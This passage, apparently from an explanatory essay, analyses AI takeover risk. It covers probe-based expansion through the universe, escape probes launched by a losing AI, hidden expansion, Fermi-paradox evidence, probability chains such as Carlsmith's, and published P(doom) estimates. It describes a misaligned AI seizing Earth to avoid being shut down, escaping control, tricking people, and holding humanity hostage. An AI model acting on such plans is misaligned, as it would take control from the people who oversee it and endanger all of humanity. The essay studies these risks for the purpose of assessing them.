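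The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch von Neumann probes at every galaxy within range. The probes don't need fuel to speed up, but they do need it to stop, and the amount rises steeply with speed. Suppose the part that must arrive intact weighs 30 grams. Stopping it from half the speed of light with a fission rocket takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, while stopping it from 80% takes one of about 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of rocket with a speed it can handle:

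| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy | Time if the arriving part weighs 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

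The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that half of that power ends up in the probes. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's formula suggests because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume that the probes slow down as space expands. A probe could get further if it stopped along the way and accelerated again.

Armstrong and Sandberg support their 30-gram figure for a machine that has to build an industry from an asteroid by pointing out that an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and grow into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe. Even with a machine that heavy, collecting the energy takes thousands of years, which is very short compared with the billions of years the journeys take.

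They consider the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck of about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. The number of probes an AI must launch for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the density of dangerous specks. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, so the plan sends 40 probes to each. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise R to about 700 trillion. An AI would then have to fly more slowly, invent a shield, or stay among the nearest galaxies.

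A superintelligence might find a better design or discover an obstacle that two researchers missed in 2013. But the plan has a lot of room for error, since an AI could use ten thousand times as much energy as planned and still need only a few years of the sun's output. If an AI securely controlled the solar system and wanted as many resources as possible, the effort of expanding would probably not stop it.

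### Why an AI might hold back

An AI with purely local goals would have less reason to expand, though it might still do so for safety. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no interest in using the universe could fill it with "police probes" to stop others from gathering resources there and using them against it. If every civilization feared that others would do this, each would have a reason to expand first.

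However, an AI that sends out copies of itself creates powerful agents it can't supervise. A message to a galaxy a billion light years away takes at least a billion years, and the reply takes even longer. Ord calculates that a probe sent more than about 8.2 billion light years away can never return or even send a signal home, because space expands too quickly. He warns that a spreading civilization's aims could drift until something very different had replaced it. An AI would face the same danger if its copies suffered damage or rewrote their own goals.

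Some of those copies might also build something that threatens all the others. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that a civilization spread over many stars would almost inevitably create a danger capable of destroying a galaxy, such as self-replicating machines, unless it had very effective government everywhere. With enough independent settlements, even a small chance of each one creating such a danger adds up over time.

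How much an AI would worry about its copies going wrong depends on its goal. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and expects 20% of its copies to go wrong and waste their galaxies. The other 80% would do what it wanted, so it would much rather launch copies than stay at home. An AI that mainly wanted to protect one planet might refuse to launch if there were even a 1% chance that a copy would come back and attack the planet. It could reduce this danger by sending copies too far away to ever return, but those copies would be little use as guards.

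Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also leaves less opportunity for goals to drift. Probes fly directly from the Sun to each galaxy, then launch more probes directly at its stars. Almost every colony would be only two or three generations from the original, which could check each probe before it left. Many writers instead imagine each colony founding the next, star by star, so that small changes build up over thousands of generations.

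### Probes that escape from a losing AI

An aligned AI that was winning a war on Earth would have to worry about what its opponent sent into space. Armstrong and Sandberg expect oppressed or criminal groups to flee Earth, and a losing AI would have the same motive. A single replicator that reached another star could build a new Dyson swarm there and use it to launch probes to other galaxies.

Launching one of the fission probes in the table at half the speed of light would take about 10²¹ joules, allowing for losses. That is more than two and a half years of humanity's energy use, at Ord's figure of about 12 trillion watts. An AI could hardly hide such a launch. But accelerating one kilogram to 1% of the speed of light takes only about 4.5 trillion joules, which a large power station generates in an hour and a quarter. The nearest other star is 4.2 light years away, so this probe would arrive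 in about 420 years. It would still need a launcher, and it would have to carry a way to brake and enough machinery to start an industry in a very small package.

The aligned AI might be able to get there first. Suppose the escaping probe travels at speed v to a star at distance d, and a faster pursuer leaves h years later at speed u. If distances are in light years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light, the pursuer arrives first when

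h + d/u < d/v

or, rearranged,

h < d × (1/v − 1/u).

If the first replicator travels at 1% of light speed to a star 4.2 light-years away, and the aligned AI's pursuer travels at 10%, the aligned AI can launch up to about 378 years later and still arrive by the same time. If both have the same top speed, it would have to launch when the replicator does. Arriving slightly later might be good enough, since the replicator would need years to build defenses.

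The calculation assumes that the aligned AI knows where the probe went. If it doesn't, it has to search or guard every star the probe could reach. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that once probes were leaving in many directions at close to the speed of light, no disaster could catch them all. The commenter meant this as a reason to hope that some of our descendants would survive, but it applies equally to a misaligned AI's probes.

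The aligned AI could instead launch its own probes at everything within reach before the escaped AI grew strong. Even after a billion-year journey, a head start of a few centuries would let its probes arrive a few centuries earlier and build a Dyson swarm before any rival arrived. Delay would be dangerous because a few hours of one star's energy may be enough to launch probes at every reachable galaxy, so an escaped AI with a single star could compete for all of them.

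This plan might be hard to accept for people who want to leave space alone, or to spend a few centuries deciding what to do with it, because they would have to agree to fill it with armed machines first. The machines would also have to remain aligned for billions of years, although nobody on Earth could correct the distant ones. People could give them narrow instructions, such as to stop any other replicator and otherwise leave the galaxy as they found it. People could then decide later what to do with space, as long as the machines interpreted the instructions correctly.

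If people and aligned AIs had already settled other stars, a misaligned AI that later took over Earth would have much more trouble taking over everything else. The essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distant settlements with their own superintelligences might survive by refusing all communication with the misaligned AI, though that AI could be very good at tricking people into listening. This protection would come too late if somebody built a misaligned superintelligence before people had settled anywhere beyond Earth.

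### Whether aliens would stop it

Some critics of Bostrom's argument doubt that any AI from Earth could take over the whole reachable universe, because other civilizations would be in the way. The universe is so old and large that ours seems very unlikely to be the first civilization to expand. An AI that conquered Earth might spread to nearby stars and then run into an older, stronger civilization.

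The objection depends on the assumption that a huge number of planets must have produced many civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how this can be wrong. In their simplified example, intelligent life needs nine things to happen, and the chance of each is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero.

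But nobody knows that each chance is 0.1. If each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. A few very low values are enough to make life extremely rare, and using only the average of 0.1 for each leaves out this possibility.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with estimates of the real quantities, such as how often stars form and how often life begins. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain, because the chemistry might happen easily or might need an extremely unlikely accident. Before considering that we see no aliens, they estimated a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Considering it raised the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%, depending on what one thinks the silence rules out.

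These percentages depend on how wide a range they allowed for the origin of life. When they used only the range of other researchers' published estimates, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10%, which is still far too high to rule out. Even if we are not alone in the observable universe, an AI could have the reachable universe to itself, since much of the observable universe is already beyond its reach.

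In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that other expanding civilizations probably exist, but very far away. They assume that evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance.

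Most advanced life should therefore appear on planets around small stars, which can last hundreds of times longer than the Sun. Unless almost all of these planets are uninhabitable, humans have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this with "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, species like ours can appear only early, before they arrive.

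Hanson and colleagues fit this model to Earth's history and the absence of visible aliens, and estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. They estimate that each will eventually have between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The argument is weaker if small stars are bad places for life, because then our early arrival needs no explanation. It also assumes that humans appeared at a fairly typical time for a species that might become grabby, which is hard to check with only one example.

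If their model is right, no AI from Earth could take over the universe, however badly misaligned it was. Even 30 million galaxies would be well under 1% of the 20 billion in Ord's estimate. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) similarly finds that if we could see one of these civilizations, it would almost certainly limit how far our descendants could expand.

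None of this would help people on Earth. The aliens would arrive hundreds of millions of years too late, and they might be no kinder than the AI. Aliens could also give a misaligned AI a reason to hurry, since any delay would let them claim space that it could have reached first. In an empty universe, it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

### What silence suggests about misaligned AI

If misaligned AIs usually take over and expand, other planets should have produced some already. We would see signs of them in the sky, or they would have reached Earth and we wouldn't be here. But we are here and have seen no such signs. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

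The "Great Filter" is whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. It could be behind us, if life or intelligence very rarely appears, or ahead of us, if civilizations like ours nearly always end before they expand. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI may be a filter ahead of us. He assumes that other civilizations arise in our galaxy and develop AI early in their technical history. If AI destroys them soon after they become able to send signals, we would be unlikely to detect any.

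Gregory Lewis develops a remark by Robin Hanson in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* and argues that this explanation fails. An AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be as visible as its makers would have been, so it couldn't explain why we see no expanding civilizations. Lewis concludes that the more confident people are that the filter is ahead of us, the less they should think misaligned, expanding AI is the main danger. People who are confident that such AI is the main danger should think that few civilizations ever got as far as ours.

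Garrett and Lewis could both be partly right. An AI might kill everyone on its planet and then break down because nobody was left to repair its power stations, or it might have a goal that kept it at home. Either way, its makers would be gone and the AI would not be visible to us. But this could explain an empty sky only if it happened almost every time. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if there had been many civilizations, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still leave far too many. Armstrong and Sandberg make the requirement stricter by including other galaxies. A civilization that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies.

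A simple calculation shows how much the silence tells us. Suppose N earlier civilizations built superintelligent AI, close enough and long enough ago for us to see the results. Suppose each had a probability x of producing an AI that expanded visibly, independently of the others. The chance that we would see nothing is

P(silence) = (1 − x)^N.

The table gives the value of x at which the chance of silence would be 5%. At higher values, silence is less likely.

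| Earlier civilizations within view (N) | Value of x that gives silence a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

If there were 1,000 such civilizations, the silence would be strong evidence that AI almost never expands visibly. If there were none, P(silence) would be 1 for every value of x, so the silence would not be evidence about AI.

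Since nobody knows N, silence can also be evidence that N is small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there were 1,000 earlier civilizations or none, and equally likely that x is 50% or zero. Silence rules out 1,000 civilizations with x at 50%, and the other three combinations remain equally likely. The probability that AI often expands then falls from one-half to one-third, and the probability that there were no earlier civilizations rises from one-half to two-thirds.

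An empty sky should lower someone's confidence that AI often expands only slightly, from 90% to about 82%, if they started with a 50% probability that there were no earlier civilizations. That second probability should rise to 91%. People with good independent reasons to expect expansion therefore need not change their minds much about AI.

Sandberg and colleagues find something similar in their more detailed model. The silence greatly lowers their estimate of how often life begins, because that estimate was so uncertain to start with, but it barely changes their estimate of how long civilizations last. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

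### Expansion that observers would miss

The calculation assumes that we would see an expanding AI if there were one within view. But if it moved fast enough, it would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from an AI a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach Earth. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would take two billion years, so people on Earth would have a billion years to see them coming. If the probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, people would have only about ten million years.

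Such an expansion would also be visible from few places. If civilizations were evenly spread through space and all began expanding at the same time in the past, at a fraction s of the speed of light, then a share s³ of those whose light from the start of the expansion has reached Earth would already have reached Earth themselves.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share that would already be here | Share we could see coming |
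|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 49% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

If civilizations expand at 99% of the speed of light, only about 30 of 1,000 earlier ones would be close enough for us to see them expanding but too far away to have already reached and displaced us. If we count only those 30, an empty sky becomes improbable when x is above about 10%, rather than 0.3%. Hanson and colleagues use this effect to estimate how fast grabby civilizations expand. In their model, the empty sky suggests that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, not that there are none.

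Our survival may be a reason to count the other 970 too, since we probably wouldn't exist if most of them had expanded. But nobody could ever observe their own nonexistence, so it isn't clear how strong this evidence is, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The limit is 0.3% if we give our survival full weight and 10% if we give it none.

An AI might also expand without making itself visible. Ord explains that a civilization could settle each galaxy but delay large construction there until the light from it could no longer warn anyone in the civilization's path. Waiting would waste some starlight, but perhaps only a small part of the energy the civilization could eventually use. Armstrong and Sandberg think taking over galaxies secretly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar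 case for machines whose industry gives off only weak signals, and recommends searching for small artefacts as well as for galaxies with missing starlight. If we would notice only one in ten expansions, seeing none among 1,000 civilizations would be compatible with about 3% of them having expanded, rather than 0.3%.

Visible expansion could come from an aligned AI as well as a misaligned one. Suppose misaligned AIs always expand visibly and aligned ones do so half the time. If 90% of civilizations lose control of their AI, 95% expand visibly. If only 10% lose control, 55% still do. In both cases, ten earlier civilizations would almost certainly have left something for us to see. An empty sky would then be evidence that there were very few civilizations, but almost no evidence about how many of them lost control.

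An aligned AI could have good reasons to leave home. The people it served might want to settle other worlds, and it might have to reach other galaxies before a misaligned AI's escaped probes took them. The silence would be more informative if aligned AIs always stayed at home. Then, if there had been 1,000 earlier civilizations, an empty sky would suggest that nearly all of them had kept control or produced misaligned AIs that didn't expand.

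## What this means for estimates of overall risk

The lack of visible alien activity in space is weak evidence about misaligned AI, so an estimate of the overall risk has to combine judgments about how likely each step in the argument is. The result depends heavily on how the steps affect one another's likelihood and on which outcome counts as a disaster.

### Multiplying the links

The probability of a universal takeover is

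P(universal takeover) = P(M) × P(U | M) × P(H | M, U) × P(R | M, U, H) × P(S | M, U, H, R) × P(E | M, U, H, R, S)

M means that a misaligned superintelligence exists, U that it wants unlimited power, H that it can defeat humans, R that no rival AI stops it, S that it accepts no lasting settlement, and E that it expands through the reachable universe. The vertical bar means "given", so P(H | M, U) is the chance that the AI can defeat humans if it exists and wants unlimited power.

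Multiplying the probabilities in this way doesn't assume that the steps are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out for a similar calculation. But each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. For example, an AI that has already got past humans and every rival has little reason to settle, so the chance that it refuses to settle should be higher than for an AI with strong opponents.

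The table shows the method with invented numbers.

| Claim | Chance if the claims above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence exists | 50% | 50% |
| It wants unlimited power | 60% | 30% |
| It can defeat humans | 70% | 21% |
| No rival AI stops it | 60% | 13% |
| It accepts no lasting settlement | 80% | 10% |
| It expands through the reachable universe | 90% | 9% |

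If people then build a strong aligned AI, and this halves the chance that no rival stops the misaligned one, the result also halves, to about 4.5%. But a strong opponent makes fighting riskier, so the misaligned AI may also be more willing to settle. If the chance that it refuses to settle halves as well, the result falls to about 2.3%. An aligned rival can therefore reduce the overall risk by more than its effect on any one of these probabilities would suggest.

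The 9% in the table is the chance of a universal takeover. The chance that humans lose control of their future is higher, because an AI could also take over only Earth. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying along one path leaves out every other path to the same end, and that people can ignore those paths only if they think their probability is zero. The example includes a 1% chance that the AI takes over but stays on Earth. It also includes a 20% chance that a misaligned superintelligence exists but doesn't want unlimited power. If a quarter of those AIs seized Earth anyway to avoid being shut down, that would add 5 percentage points, and the total chance of a takeover would be about 15%.

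### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made an estimate of this kind that people still argue about. He considered AIs, not necessarily superintelligent, that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

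| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AIs in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
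| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Their loss of power is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit every premise.

The fifth premise, that harmful power-seeking leads to full disempowerment, covers several of the links. The AIs have to defeat humans, get past any AIs that defend them, and reject or outlast any settlement. Carlsmith gives this only 40% because the harm it starts from, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused and far from control of the world. He expects major incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after serious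 accidents.

Such responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if careful companies couldn't compete with careless ones. Some misaligned AIs might wait for years before trying to seize power. Carlsmith thinks an agreement to share power would be possible but unstable, since misaligned AIs with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more. The overall estimate would be 1.3% if the fifth premise had a probability of 10%, and about 10% if that probability were 80%.

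In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall risk estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith's first two premises were forecasts in 2021. Someone who now regards both as settled would multiply only the other four probabilities and get about 10%. None of the premises is about space, because people who permanently lose power on Earth lose their future whether or not the AI expands into space. A universal takeover would therefore be less likely than the catastrophe whose probability Carlsmith estimated.

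### Whether long chains understate the risk

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

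Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra step makes the product smaller.

A recent dispute about the chance of human extinction or disempowerment turns on the first of these mistakes. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% by listing five things that could save humanity. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets them out in a critical reply:

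| What could save humanity | Chance, if everything above it has failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AIs that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| People notice the danger, shut the AIs down and ban them | 60% |
| The AIs are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

A catastrophe requires all five protections to fail, and multiplying their estimated chances of failure (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives about 2.6%. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog had already defended the method in his original article, writing that he assumed at each step that the earlier protections had failed, and that people often make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply.

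For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each then has a 70% chance of working overall. The chance that both fail is about 15%, not the 9% given by multiplying their 30% chances of failure, because if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and better methods are then more likely to fail too. Using 15% in the blogger's chain raises his final answer from 2.6% to 4.4%. That is a large relative increase, but 4.4% is still far below the near-certainty that MIRI's leaders express.

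Carlsmith accepts that long chains can mislead people and tried rewriting his argument with only three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. As he admits, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that people who don't divide a claim into parts may not notice how many things have to be true. A comment reproduced below Yudkowsky's post says that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

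TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people can also overstate a risk by listing many routes to it and overestimating the probability of each. If someone gives seven independent routes to disaster a 10% chance each, the total risk comes to 52%. If each route really has a 2% chance, the total is 13%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps suits estimates of universal takeover, which requires every step to happen. The objection to this method has more force against low estimates of a takeover of Earth, because AIs could gain control of Earth in several ways and a single series of steps describes only one of them.

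### When several AIs exist

The chain includes only one misaligned AI, but several companies might build superintelligences at about the same time. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of being misaligned. The risk depends on what it takes for a misaligned AI to win.

If the first AI gains control before the others can respond, only its goals matter, so the risk is 30%. If any misaligned AI can cause a disaster, people are safe only when all five are aligned, so the risk is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, disaster requires all five to be misaligned, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

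These calculations treat each AI's alignment as independent of the others', but AIs from different companies may share the same flaws. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all five share one fate, so that they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and a 20% chance that they are independent. If any misaligned AI is enough for disaster, the risk becomes

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 83% ≈ 41%.

The table gives the results for each assumption, including an intermediate case in which the larger group wins.

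| What decides the outcome | Risk if the AIs are independent | Risk with an 80% chance of a shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI decides everything | 30% | 30% |
| Any misaligned AI is enough for disaster | 83% | 41% |
| The majority wins | 16% | 27% |
| One aligned AI is enough for safety | 0.2% | 24% |

Whether a single aligned AI can protect people from all the others greatly affects the overall risk if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. It matters much less if the AIs will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, because the risk then stays fairly close to the 30% chance that a given AI is misaligned. A company that adds a fifth AI to four similar ones therefore gives people little extra protection.

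Harms describes a case where a single misaligned, power-hungry superintelligence might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life, even if the vast majority of superintelligences were aligned. In a slower contest over money and computers, the aligned majority would have a better chance of containing it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein view having many AIs more favourably because their thought experiment gives each AI only a 10% chance of being aligned. If one aligned AI is enough for safety and the AIs are independent, the risk falls from 90% with one AI to 59% with five, 12% with twenty and 0.5% with fifty.

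With an 80% chance of a shared fate, the risk can't fall below 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, however many AIs there are. If a single aligned AI can protect people, having many AIs instead of one lowers the risk by up to 18 percentage points, from 90% to 72%. Even if any misaligned AI is enough for disaster, having many raises the risk only to 92%.

If each AI has only a 30% chance of being misaligned, and the chance of a shared fate is still 80%, having many AIs could lower the risk from 30% to 24% or raise it to 44%. The case for many AIs is therefore strongest when people expect alignment to fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that if many AIs were likely to fight endless wars, people might be safer facing the risk once, with a single AI.

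### Risk that builds up over time

Stopping one misaligned AI doesn't prevent somebody from building another. If there is a probability p each year that a new misaligned AI takes over, and the years are independent, the risk over n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 1% annual risk adds up to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suggests that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may lead people to underestimate the risk, because it treats safety as avoiding a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how likely people are to reach a state in which a catastrophe stays extremely unlikely.

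An aligned defence can completely change the long-run risk, but only if it keeps improving. The table compares three cases, each starting with ten years of risk at 1% a year.

| What happens after the first ten years | Total risk after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly risk stays at 1% | 39% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| A defence cuts it to 0.1%, where it stays | 13% | 17% | 66% |
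| A defence makes it fall by a tenth every year | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The defence that holds the yearly risk at 0.1% looks better at first, but a takeover would still probably happen within a thousand years. Under the improving defence, the yearly risks shrink so quickly that nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. In general, people have a chance of staying safe forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years.

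Carlsmith's discussion of how people might correct failures suggests that, for a defence to last, people would have to disable the AI that caused the trouble and also make alignment easier, weaken the incentives to use dangerous AIs, or reduce the number of groups able to take the risk. The defence would also have to stay aligned, because if it had a 0.1% chance each year of turning against people, the table's second row would apply again.

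Assuming the same risk every year over a long period can exaggerate the danger, however. Harms gives the example of a 99% chance of survival each year for a century. Nobody knows enough about the year 2093 to choose 99% for it, and people who had survived until then would have learned something about how dangerous AI is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk of a takeover is 2% and a 50% chance that it is zero. The average risk in the first year is 1%, but the risk over a century is 43%, lower than the 63% that a constant 1% yearly risk would give. After 50 years without a takeover, the chance that the yearly risk is 2% falls from 50% to about 27%, and the estimated risk for the next year falls from 1% to about 0.5%. These estimates should fall less if a misaligned AI might be waiting for a better opportunity, because decades without a takeover would then be weaker evidence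 of safety.

### The chance of takeover and the share lost

Two people can agree about the chance of a takeover but disagree about how much humanity is likely to lose. The expected share of resources lost is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the share that humans and the AIs serving them would lose. The probabilities here are again invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the reachable universe that humans lose | Contribution to the expected loss |
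|---|---|---|---|
| No misaligned AI gains lasting power | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| A settlement gives misaligned AIs half | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| A takeover confined to Earth | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| A universal takeover | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The chance of a universal takeover is 10%, the chance of any takeover is 15%, and the expected share of the universe that people lose is 22.5%. The expected loss is larger than the chance of any takeover because people give up resources in a settlement but keep control. People also lose the whole universe in a takeover confined to Earth, even if the AI never uses the rest, because they can no longer decide to go there.

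How much humanity loses is a poor guide to whether anyone survives. Redwood Research estimates that humanity would probably avoid extinction after a takeover. The survivors could live comfortably even though humanity had lost more than 99.9% of what it might have had.

How much it matters to lose a share of the reachable universe depends on what people want it for. If they mainly want everyone now alive to have a long and good life, half of it is practically as good as all of it. They would care about avoiding a takeover but wouldn't mind a settlement that gives the AI a large share. If they think twice as many galaxies could hold twice as much of value, a settlement that gives away half is half as bad as losing everything.

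Humanity could also lose most of its potential without misaligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against the common view that the future will be either excellent or terrible depending only on whether people align AI. For example, a small group might use an aligned superintelligence to seize power, or countries might make bad, irreversible decisions about who owns resources in space. These outcomes should count toward estimates of lost potential but not estimates of AI takeover.

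### What published estimates refer to

People often give their estimates as "P(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom).

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting a colleague who had just resigned over the danger (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he also thinks AIs might take over and leave people alive, his estimate for takeover must be higher. Greenblatt thinks a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction. Combined with a 10% chance of extinction, that implies about a 40% chance of takeover, assuming AI could kill everyone only by taking over.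 Hubinger has not said that he accepts Greenblatt's figure.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate alongside those of Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Hinton's estimate covers much the same event as Hubinger's, but without the ten-year limit. Amodei's could include a war or a dictatorship that people run with AI, so his higher figure doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton is.

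In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a more precisely defined disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress was slow. These estimates include engineered diseases that people release with AI's help, but exclude a takeover in which few people die.

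*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", taken from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much of the same text and could easily share the same mistake.

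| Source | Estimate | Kind of event | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | None given |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Unclear; could include any very bad outcome | None given |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | 2% or 10% | Mass death | By 2100, with slow or rapid AI progress |
| Median language model (2026) | 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given |
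| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI | Any time until the very distant future |
| Carlsmith (2022) | Over 10% | A takeover that destroys most of humanity's potential | By 2070 |

None of these estimates gives the chance of an AI takeover of the universe or the chance that a misaligned superintelligence will exist, though the chains contain rough equivalents of the second. Bentham's Bulldog implies about an 8% chance that people build AIs able to seize power and fail to align them. Carlsmith's first four premises give a 14% chance of AIs that seek power and do great damage. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers misaligned AIs that could seize power and the second covers AIs that have already tried to gain some.

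Estimates can sometimes be compared in one direction. If AI killed everyone within ten years, it would almost certainly kill a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies at least a 10% chance of the institute's catastrophe within a decade. The median expert gave it only a 5% chance by 2050 even with rapid progress, so Hubinger is clearly more pessimistic. The reverse comparison doesn't work, because an expert who expects a catastrophe to kill a tenth of humanity may not expect it to kill everyone.

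Combining estimates of different events causes more trouble. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) starts with the author's own chain, which gives a 42.22% risk. The author then gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, whose median estimate in the institute's survey was 0.88% by 2050:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%

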